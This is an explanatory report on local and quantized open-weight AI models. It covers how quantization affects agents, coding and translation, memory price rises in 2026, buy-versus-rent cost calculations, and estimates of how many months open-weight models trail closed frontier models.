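An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a database search or a program that runs code. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service calls. Google's Gemma-4-31B completed nearly as many telecom tasks at 4 bits (65.4%) as at 16 bits (66.7%), but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

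The final score barely moved because the test allows ten failed calls per task, which was usually enough for the model to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only the tasks the model completed with at most two failed calls, they found a gap of 16.7 points. The stricter figure is probably more relevant to a business whose agent can issue refunds or delete records.

The damage depended on the model. Alibaba's Qwen-3.6 models almost never called missing tools at 16 bits and still rarely did at 4 bits. Quantization mostly multiplied mistakes that a model already made, so it did little harm to models that rarely made them. A prompt asking the model to diagnose and repair each failed call restored the score Gemma had lost.

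The coding results are less clear. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four models competition programming problems and let them run and revise their code. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount at 4 bits. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from solving 13.9% of the problems to about 11% with both GPTQ and AWQ. With so few problems solved, the test could easily miss a real loss of that size. At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 17 problems without running its code first. With AWQ it solved none that way, but it made up most of the difference by testing and revising.

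Small tests of quantized agents can give contradictory results. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recover from temporary tool failures. For one model, the 8-bit version did anywhere from 50 points worse to 35 points better than the 4-bit version, depending on the prompt.

People running quantized models at home may have more trouble than the benchmarks suggest. In *auto-bench*, the security researcher Schwartz (2026) wrote that most quantized open models "simply don't work" as agents without a lot of trial and error, because they got stuck in loops or wrote tool calls with the wrong syntax. But in Schwartz's later tests of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reported in the third post in the series, 8-bit and 5-bit versions solved more coding tasks than the 16-bit version in the same software. The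 16-bit version ran out of time far more often. On a slow machine with a deadline, a smaller version can do better because it is faster.

### Languages other than English

Marie and Fujita tested quantized models on translation between English and 55 other languages, scoring them with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. At 4 bits, the large models mostly lost less than a point. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 lost 0.3 points translating from French with one popular quantization method, but 9.7 from Malayalam, a language of southern India. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points translating into Japanese or French and as many as 17 into Bengali or Malayalam. COMET scores aren't strictly comparable between languages, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this wide. Models lost more in languages they translated poorly before quantization.

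English calibration data might be part of the cause, since GPTQ and AWQ use that text to determine what to protect. When Chimoto and colleagues calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on text from over a hundred languages instead, its score on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 48.9% to 50.5%, a gain not much larger than the margin of error. Calibrating on Swahili alone lowered the score to 44.3%. Marie and Fujita found that calibrating on Bengali made almost no difference at 4 bits and helped only at 2 bits.

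*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports that llama.cpp versions of Llama 3.3 70B lose no more quality in other languages than in English. This fits with the finding that large models lose little. The result is of little help to a Malayalam speaker with a cheap laptop, who has to use a small model and so faces both the greater loss in small models and the extra loss in languages other than English.

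### Compressing the conversation

Users can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores earlier tokens. Migdał's 27-billion-parameter model needs about 2.3 GB of cache per 32,000 tokens at 16 bits, so a 4-bit cache would hold roughly four times as much text in the same memory.

Here too, 4 bits mostly preserves quality, but 2 bits does not. In *Kitty* (2025), a 4-bit cache barely lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, while a 2-bit cache lowered them by 15 and 10 points on average. *UltraQuant* (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker AMD and two universities, tested a 4-bit cache with agents fixing real software bugs. MiniMax M2.5 fixed 59 of 100 bugs instead of 62, and Qwen3-235B fixed 24 instead of 28. Qwen fixed only 21 with an 8-bit cache, fewer than with the 4-bit one, so differences of a few bugs may be chance. MiniMax also scored 7 points lower on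 finding facts in long documents, while a Qwen3.5 model's score did not drop.

Newer designs that replace part of the cache with a running summary lose accuracy more easily when quantized. In *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), a 4-bit cache left accuracy on a reasoning test at 59.5%, but storing the summary at 8 bits to save more memory cut it to 34.5%. The model rewrites the summary with every token, so rounding errors build up over a long chain of reasoning.

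### A larger model or more bits

For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at low precision usually beats a smaller one at high precision, down to about 4 bits. In Lee, Park and colleagues' results, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 averaged 67.4 with 4-bit AWQ, with weights taking 4 GB. The 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 scored 61.5 at 16 bits, taking 6 GB. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning models when the cache counts towards the memory: a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits beat a 1.7-billion one at 8 bits, even though the smaller model had room for nearly twice as much reasoning.

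Below 4 bits, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one stored at higher precision. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives scores for a family of very small models on eight tests. The 1-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2 at 4 bits, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.1 at 3 bits, although its weights took slightly more memory. At 2 bits, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.2, less than a 4-bit model with a twelfth as many parameters.

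Larger models can use fewer bits per weight before this happens. Migdał's 10.7 GB 2-bit file passed about as many coding tasks as Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic. Someone with a 12 GB graphics card might therefore choose it, though it would leave little room for the cache. With 24 GB, the 17 GB version is the better choice and leaves room for about 64,000 tokens of conversation.

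## What the hardware costs, and when renting is cheaper

Users can fit a model onto a computer either by storing it in fewer bits or by buying more memory, which became much more expensive in 2026.

### Machines for local AI

Most computers keep the graphics card's fast memory separate from the ordinary kind, and even a top gaming card has only 32 GB. People who want to run larger models at home often choose a small desktop with "unified memory" instead, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share. A model can then use nearly all of it at a reasonable speed. Prices of three well-known machines of this kind have risen steeply:

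| Machine | Earlier price | Later price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Desktop, 128 GB | $1,999 (February 2025) | $3,449 (July 2026) | 73% |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, 128 GB | $3,999 (at launch) | $6,995 (October 2026) | 75% |
| Apple Mac Studio, 512 GB | $9,499 (M3 Ultra chip) | $22,299 (M5 Ultra chip, October 2026) | 135% |

Engadget's *Framework increases Desktop prices by up to $460 due to RAM crisis* put the 128 GB version of the Desktop, made by the American repairable-computer company Framework, at $2,459 in January 2026, when the 32 GB and 64 GB versions had gone up by only $40 each. Several more increases followed, and the review site Notebookcheck gave the price as $3,449 in July. A newer version with 192 GB went on pre-order on September 30 from $6,469, according to Sina's *锐龙AI Max+ PRO 495版Framework Desktop预售，6,469美元起* (2026). A rival mini PC with the same processor and amount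 of memory cost $7,399 (TechSpot's *One of the first Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 PCs costs $7,399* (2026)).

Nvidia raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 in February. *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (NVIDIA, 2026) attributed the increase to memory supply and confirmed that the hardware hadn't changed. Some shops still sold the machine for close to its launch price in September, but the official price rose to $6,995 in October (Funk, 2026, *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*). Nvidia also introduced a 64 GB version for $4,999. *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) presented it as a cheaper option, though it costs $1,000 more than the original did at launch and has half the memory.

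Apple stopped selling the 512 GB Mac Studio for part of 2026, according to the hobbyist site CraftRigs. The earlier model had started at $9,499 (JLW Newsletter, *Hardware Showdown*). The option returned on October 28 with a newer chip at $22,299, of which the memory upgrade accounted for $15,500 (MacRumors, *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299*, 2026). TechRadar calculated that the upgrade cost about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as in 2025 (*Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). Two 256 GB machines at $10,799 each provide the same total memory for $701 less (Udinmwen, *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*, 2026), but a model split across the two would usually run no faster than on one.

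Twelve 128 GB desktops, which together have barely enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro, would have cost about $24,000 at Framework's original price and cost about $41,000 at the July price. They would still generate only about 2 tokens per second.

### Why memory is short

The main cause is the construction of AI data centres. *Navigating the volatile silicon market* (Patel, 2026), in Framework's public log of its price changes, gives the example of a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 servers. The rack uses 20 terabytes of the very fast memory that sits next to AI chips and 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X, the type of memory used in the DGX Spark and the Framework Desktop. That is enough LPDDR5X for a thousand laptops or about 130 desktops with 128 GB each, and a large AI data centre has thousands of racks.

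Only three big companies, Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung, still make most of the world's memory chips. Patel writes that the industry's repeated booms and busts made them reluctant to spend billions of dollars on new factories before the demand was there. The demand has now arrived, but new factories will take years. The manufacturers also give priority to server memory, which earns them more than memory for PCs.

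Home buyers compete with companies for the remaining supply. In May 2026 Framework raised the price of its 128 GB desktop outside its usual monthly schedule, because large orders from companies had helped use up the machines it had built with cheaper memory. Laptop buyers have fared even worse. In July Framework's 32 GB module for one laptop went from $439 to $800 and the 64 GB module from $849 to $1,600, according to TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices overnight* (2026). Prices do sometimes fall, as in September, when Framework found a cheaper batch of those modules and refunded the difference to customers who had already paid. But in November it raised the price of its entry-level ready-built laptops with 8 GB, so the shortage has reached people who aren't interested in AI.

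Companies that host models face higher prices too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reports that Nvidia's largest customers expect the increase in early 2027, also because of memory. This rise is much smaller than the one home buyers faced in 2026, although it may come on top of earlier increases.

### What people already own

Most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 GB of memory, and higher-end gaming laptops have 32 GB, according to *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026). New laptops built for local AI have up to 128 GB and cost up to $6,000.

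An 8 GB laptop can run a 4-billion-parameter model at a comfortable speed. A 16 GB laptop is slightly too small for the 3-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen4, which needs about 18 GB. It could fit the 10.7 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B that Migdał tested, but without a good graphics card the model would write fewer than 5 tokens per second. A machine with 128 GB removes these limits and can run much larger models. Framework's 192 GB desktop, for instance, can run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters (Framework).

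Few people can afford that step. At $6,995, a DGX Spark costs someone earning $60,000 a year about six weeks' pay before tax. For someone living on $10 a day, it costs almost two years' income, and even the Framework Desktop costs most of a year's. Billions of people live on less than $10 a day. By this report's definition, people who own 128 GB machines belong to an elite of money, technical skill or both.

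### Does buying a machine pay for itself?

Owners often justify these machines as a way to stop paying for AI. Whether the machines save money depends on how many tokens they produce and what a host would charge for the same tokens.

A DGX Spark generating 30 tokens per second, a realistic speed for a mixture-of-experts model, would produce about 946 million tokens running nonstop for a year. If a host charges $0.40 per million tokens for the same open-weight model, that output would cost about $380 from the host. At the machine's February price of $4,699, it would take over 12 years to recover the cost, and at $6,995 it takes more than 18.

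The Spark draws about 170 watts, according to the comparison site sparkbench (2026), which comes to 1,490 kilowatt-hours over a year of continuous use. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $223 and reduces the saving to $155 a year, so the machine takes 45 years to pay for itself. Above about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, it never pays for itself, because the electricity alone costs more than buying the tokens.

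Counting only the tokens the machine writes understates the cost of renting, though, because hosts also charge for the tokens a model reads. An agent working through a folder of code may read ten tokens or more for each one it writes. Suppose the host charges $0.10 per million tokens read, and the Spark reads 1,000 tokens per second. Reading ten tokens and writing one then takes about 0.043 seconds. Over a year of nonstop work, the machine reads 7.3 billion tokens and writes 728 million. The host would charge $1,019 for the same work.

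But nobody's home computer is busy around the clock. Someone who keeps one busy for two hours a day, which is a lot for one person, gets a twelfth of that value.

| How the owner uses the machine | Cost of the same tokens from a host, per year | Electricity per year | Years to recover $6,995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, nonstop | $378 | $223 | 45 |
| Reading ten tokens for each one written, nonstop | $1,019 | $223 | 9 |
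| The same mix, two hours a day | $85 | $19 | 105 |

The hosted prices here are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. In the second row, doubling both prices would shorten the 9 years to about 4, and halving them would lengthen it to about 24. The discounts hosts often give on recently processed text would also lengthen the period. In the third row, no plausible hosted price would make buying worthwhile. Even if the host charged ten times as much, the owner would need more than eight years to recover the money, and by then the machine would be very old.

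The calculation also depends on how well the model suits the machine. The Spark's memory bandwidth is 273 GB per second (heise's *AI Workstation Nvidia DGX Spark*), and the product site Verdict Reviews reports that a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits generates only about 2.7 tokens per second. At that speed, electricity alone costs about $2.60 per million tokens.

Many enthusiasts compare the machine with a subscription instead. Ackerman notes that people pay $20 to $200 a month for ChatGPT or Claude. A DGX Spark costs about as much as three years of subscription at $200 a month, or 29 years at $20. But the $200 subscription gives access to the strongest closed models, and Ackerman concedes that local models aren't as good, though they are getting close for everyday tasks. Anyone who would be happy with a local model could also use the same model from a host, at a fraction of the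 subscription price. The comparison therefore supports switching to open weights more than buying hardware.

Renting a server falls somewhere in between, because the user pays for idle time until they switch it off. If a suitable server costs $3 an hour, the price of a DGX Spark would cover about 2,300 hours of rental, or more than six years at an hour a day, probably on a faster chip. Left running, the server would cost the same amount in a little over three months. Renting is therefore cheaper than buying for occasional work on models too large for one's own computer, and for experiments that need full control of the model, but it is rarely cheaper than a host for ordinary questions.

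### Why a host can charge so little

A host's biggest advantage is batching, which means answering many people at once with one copy of the weights. Reading the weights takes most of the time, so a chip with 32 conversations open can load each weight once and use it for the next token of all 32.

The A100 in the earlier example reads 2,039 GB per second and runs a 14 GB model. If the cache for each conversation takes another 0.5 GB, then with one user the chip reads 14.5 GB for every token and can write at most about 140 tokens per second. With 32 users, it reads the 14 GB of weights once, plus 16 GB of caches, to write one token for each user, and it can do this about 68 times per second. Each user's answer arrives at half the speed, still much faster than anyone reads, but the chip writes about 2,200 tokens per second in total, more than 15 times as many.

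Batching saves memory too. If the 32 users ran the model on their own computers, they would need 32 copies of the weights and about 464 GB in total, compared with 30 GB for the host. The users would also leave their computers idle most of the day, while a host with customers in many time zones can keep its chips busy.

The caches grow with the number of users and the length of their conversations. Eventually the chip spends most of its time reading the caches instead of the weights, and adding users then slows everyone down without producing many more tokens.

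Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the memory in people's computers a "terrible" use of a scarce resource and argued that it belongs in data centres, according to the Tom's Guide article *Sam Altman says your laptop RAM is a 'terrible’ allocation*. Memory in a data centre does produce more answers per gigabyte, 15 times as many in the example above. But people also use their laptop's memory for everything else they do, and OpenAI needs a great deal of memory itself. The argument also leaves out control, because if all the memory sat in data centres, every user would depend on a handful of companies for answers.

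A small office can use batching too. If ten colleagues share a DGX Spark and it generates 150 tokens per second in total instead of 30, a year of nonstop output is worth about $1,900, and the machine pays for itself in just over four years. If it runs only in office hours and sits idle on nights and weekends, that takes more than 17 years.

### How fast hosted prices fall

Hosted prices fell quickly in the years before memory became scarce. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given test score fell between April 2024 and late 2025. They calculated this cost by multiplying the tokens each model used on the whole test by the lowest price any host charged. They used this measure instead of price per token because newer models often write many more tokens of reasoning before they answer, which can offset a lower price per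 token.

Gundlach and colleagues found that, for the models with the best score for their price, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year on graduate-level science questions and competition maths. At a factor of 5, a job that costs $1 today would cost 20 cents in a year and 4 cents in two. When they included all models, the rate was almost half as high. They had only 19 models for software engineering, too few to show that prices had fallen at all.

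For the highest-scoring group on the science test, the cost fell by a factor of 31 per year, while for the lowest-scoring group it fell by a factor of only 1.7. People content with a weak model have gained much less from falling prices, though weak models were already cheap. People who always want the best model haven't seen their bills fall, because the strongest models are larger and reason for longer. The total cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose.

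Open weights are partly responsible for low prices, because hosts that offer the same model compete on price and can't charge much more than their hardware costs. Gundlach and colleagues relied on this to estimate how much prices fell because of better algorithms and models. They looked only at open-weight models, adjusted for the falling price of hardware, and found that prices fell by a factor of about 3 per year from these improvements alone.

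The factor of 3 also helps home users, who can download next year's better model and run it on the same computer. They miss out on the remainder, a factor of roughly 2 or 3 per year from cheaper hardware and stronger competition among hosts. Suppose hosts halve the price of a token every year. The tokens that a Spark can process running nonstop would be worth $1,019 in the first year, about $510 in the second and $255 in the third. However long the machine runs, the total would never exceed about $2,040, less than a third of its price.

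A continued shortage could slow this down by making the hosts' own servers more expensive. People who bought their own hardware before prices rose were lucky. A Framework Desktop bought for $1,999 in 2025 would now cost $1,450 more to replace, and its owner may be able to sell it for more than they paid. Anyone buying at today's prices risks memory getting cheaper again once the new factories open.

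### When running locally makes sense

The case for running models locally is much stronger when the user has a reason other than money, most commonly privacy. A law firm or clinic that isn't allowed to send its files to an outside company can't use an ordinary host, so the right comparison is between buying a machine and not using AI for those files. Ackerman thinks privacy is the real selling point of local AI for many people, especially businesses. A rented server is a partial alternative, but the files still pass through someone else's computer.

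Some people also have no reliable internet connection. A ship's engineer or a health worker in a village without mobile coverage can use a small model on a laptop, but not a hosted one. Their alternative is no model at all, so it hardly matters that the small model would score poorly against a frontier model.

Others want predictable costs. Companies can raise subscription prices or quietly reduce how much a subscription covers, which Ackerman compares to selling a smaller packet at the same price. A computer's price is fixed at purchase, and the model on it stays the same until the owner changes it. Framework makes this argument to sell its 192 GB desktop, which it presents as a way to own AI hardware while data centres consume the world's chips. Framework profits from the argument, but it is right that owning the hardware gives buyers more control. How much that control is worth depends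 on the buyer. In the two-hours-a-day example, the buyer spends nearly $7,000 to save $66 a year.

Steady, heavy use is the best financial argument for buying hardware, but even that argument is weaker than it looks. The forum member who processed 8 billion tokens at home instead of paying a provider saved $380. At 1,000 tokens per second, a job that size takes three months. A buyer at October's price would need about five years of such jobs, run back-to-back, to recover the cost of a DGX Spark. A company with that much work, and the ability to keep the machine busy at night, might reasonably buy one, particularly if it would otherwise use an expensive host.

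People who already own suitable hardware pay only for electricity. A gamer with a 24 GB graphics card can run the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B, and a student with an 8 GB laptop can run a 4-billion-parameter model. If the laptop draws 30 watts while writing 25 tokens per second, a million tokens take about 11 hours and cost 5 cents in electricity. The forum member's cheapest provider charged the same, so the student saves almost nothing, but can use the model without a connection, an account or a bank card.

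## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The student's 4-billion-parameter model costs almost nothing to run, but it is much weaker than the models behind a ChatGPT or Claude subscription. How far open-weight models trail the frontier, meaning the strongest publicly available models at a given date, depends on the hardware. People with a server or access to a hosted model can use the best open-weight model, while those with only a laptop or gaming card are limited to the best one that fits in memory, which is further behind.

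Researchers usually express both gaps as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

### The best open-weight model against the best closed one

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

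This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Ergo was 175. There is little trend in these figures.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its own index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it calculated how long before that day the best closed model had last scored no higher than the day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in a similar calculation for January 2023 to October 2025.

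The estimated lag depends on what "no better" means. The index scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

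The gap in points supports the longer figure. The best open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the closed frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Open-weight models also trail by a relatively long time in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch's index that includes only hacking and security tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

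*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), used the institute's own tests to put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the previous GLM model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

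CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber at its release, but that it was still well behind the strongest closed American models. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's June model on three new, better-defended networks. Moonshot released the weights in November, a lag of about five months.

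### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes only from different ways of counting the lag. Raschka's 64 days is the lag on release day, Raschka's 93 days is the lag a month later, and Epoch's four months is an average over many days, so the three figures could be consistent. Epoch's October figure for cyber also measures the lag as of October, two months after GLM-5.3 became public knowledge.

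The choice of test affects the measured gap more. Developers can train models on questions very similar to those in a public benchmark, while the owners of private benchmarks keep their questions secret. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch gives this difference as one reason its own estimate of four months may be too low, and suggests that open-weight developers work harder at raising their public scores.

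Private tests might exaggerate the lag a little. To keep their questions secret, testers often send them to an independent host instead of the model's developer, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. This is unlikely to explain a difference of four months.

Results also vary a lot between tests of the same skill. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on two security benchmarks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On CyberGym, where models look for known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5% and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest models that Anthropic and OpenAI had on sale. On ExploitBench, where models have to turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, it came third behind those two. Whether open weights appear ahead or behind therefore depends on the test. Scores also rise when a model gets more time to think, so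 a comparison depends on how much computing each model used.

Models are even harder to compare on work that no benchmark covers. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing a chart or drafting a short research article. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks like data analysis, and that open-weight models struggled even on those. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Kimi K3 may score above Claude Fable 5 on the firm's own mix of benchmarks, but that the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work.

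Three months is probably the lowest defensible estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Six or seven months is a better guess for demanding work, and the lag may be even longer on private tests.

### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it 8.5 months later. The agent era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. In each era, open-weight models caught up in about half the time they had taken in the previous one.

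But new frontier models also came out faster, on average every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, enough time for about two frontier releases, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, enough for almost three. They got faster at matching a given model without getting noticeably closer to the frontier, which fits Epoch's finding that the average lag went from three months to four.

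### The best model for a home machine

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that anyone with a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch first estimated that the card could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. The card's 32 GB of memory is about 29.8 GiB. Epoch set aside 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for other software, and assumed that each parameter takes 0.54 bytes at 4 bits. Newer models have much smaller caches than Epoch assumed, but actual 4-bit files are somewhat larger, so 40 billion is still a reasonable upper limit.

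Epoch then drew a trend line through the best scores of models under that ceiling, drew another through the best scores of any model, and measured the average distance between them:

| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

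The lag was longer in LM Arena's user votes than on the exams. Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than 6 to 12 months. However, small models were then gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for frontier models.

More recent scores suggest a lag of roughly 10 to 11 months. On Epoch's index, a hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which was released in February 2026 and is small enough for the card, scored 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.6 in March 2025, about 11 months earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest closed models in February 2026, scored 156.6, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes ten months to advance by that 11.7-point gap. Neither estimate is precise, because the plausible range for the Qwen model's score is 141 to 151, which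 equals almost nine months of frontier progress.

Coding results look much better. In Migdał's August tests, even the 2-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B roughly matched Claude Opus 4.7, released in April. On that one benchmark, a home model was only about four months behind. The benchmark is public and fairly small, so some of this result may come from tuning to it.

Small models also tend to be weaker on facts than on coding, probably because they have fewer parameters in which to store knowledge. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk about local AI, Osman (2026) says the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 beat a 397-billion-parameter model from a few months earlier. Published scores support this for some coding tests, but the larger model scored higher on several knowledge and reasoning tests.

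Together, these results suggest that in 2026 a person with a good gaming card was using something close to the frontier of ten months or a year earlier, and sometimes much less than that for coding. People with an ordinary 8 GB laptop were further behind.

### A forecast for late 2027

Osman predicts that by late 2027, roughly 18 months after the talk, a 32 GB gaming card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, and calls this estimate conservative. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, too many to fit on such a card, but Osman expects a future model with 40 billion or fewer to match it.

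The forecast rests on a pattern called the densing law. A study of 51 open base models found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every 3.5 months. At that rate, matching a 744-billion-parameter model with a 40-billion-parameter one would take about 4.2 halvings, or 15 months. Getting down to 27 billion, which would also leave plenty of room for long conversations, would take about 17 months. Both are slightly sooner than the forecast requires.

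The law might not hold, though. The study used five tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and short programs, none of which resembles the work of an agent working for hours on a codebase. There must also be a limit to how much factual knowledge fits in 40 billion parameters, but nobody knows what it is. Osman, who runs a company that helps people deploy local models, also has a commercial interest in this optimism.

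Still, the forecast looks likely to come true for coding, because Qwen3.8 27B was already close to a closed model from April 2026. For broad knowledge, it could easily come true late. Either way, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's tests date from November 2025 to February 2026, so by the end of 2027 they will be about two years old and far behind the frontier.

### What a lag means for the length of a task

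"Three months behind" sounds like very little, but AI has been improving so quickly that it can be a lot. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. The effect of a lag follows from the doubling time:

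how many times shorter = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

| Lag | Roughly who has it | Tasks are shorter by a factor of | Time horizon if the frontier is at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Users of the best open-weight model, on the most flattering measure | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 7 months | The same users, on the harder cyber tests | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 12 months | Owners of a gaming card, on the longer estimate | 10 | 2.7 hours |

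A person at the bottom of the table can give a model a morning's work instead of three or four days' work. That is still much more than the hour or so of work that the best models could do at the start of 2025.

The calculation assumes that an open-weight model that matches an older closed model on a benchmark also matches it on long tasks. AISI's results give some reason to doubt this. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but up to seven on the long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on short tasks, and on the long attack it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. If the lag is longer for long tasks, the open-weight time horizons in the table are too high. AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker because it has fewer long attacks than short tasks.

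The doubling time is also measured on work where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI points out that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. If models improve more slowly at tasks such as writing a legal strategy, a seven-month lag matters less to the user there. Doubling times differ even between technical fields. In a study of hacking tasks reported by The Decoder, time horizons doubled every 5.7 months and open models were also about 5.7 months behind, so they could handle tasks about half as long as frontier models could.

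The long time horizons are uncertain. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR 2026), and METR has since had to build harder ones. The factors in the table depend only on the doubling time, not on the 27 hours.

### What small models can already do

Most people use AI for everyday requests rather than 27 hours of work. A lag of a year may make no difference when they want an email fixed, a medical term explained or help with homework.

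In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many such requests a local model can handle. They gave about a million standalone questions to more than 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters. Half the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the others were reasoning problems. If a question had a known answer, the local model had to get it right. For chat, another AI model judged whether the local answer was at least as good as one from a much larger model.

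The headline result, that local models could handle 88.7% of the questions, counts a question if at least one of the models got it right. This assumes the user always knows in advance which model to ask, which nobody does. By this measure, the local models even beat the best closed models on three of the four sets of questions, partly because there were many more local models to choose from. On a multiple-choice exam with ten options, a large enough group of models will get some questions right by luck.

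The figures for single models are more useful to someone with one computer:

| Model | Share of questions handled |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.4% |

At 4 bits, an 8 GB laptop can run the first of these, and a 16 GB laptop can run the first two and, barely, the third. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b counts as local because few of its parameters are active for each token, but it needs a machine with about 128 GB of memory.

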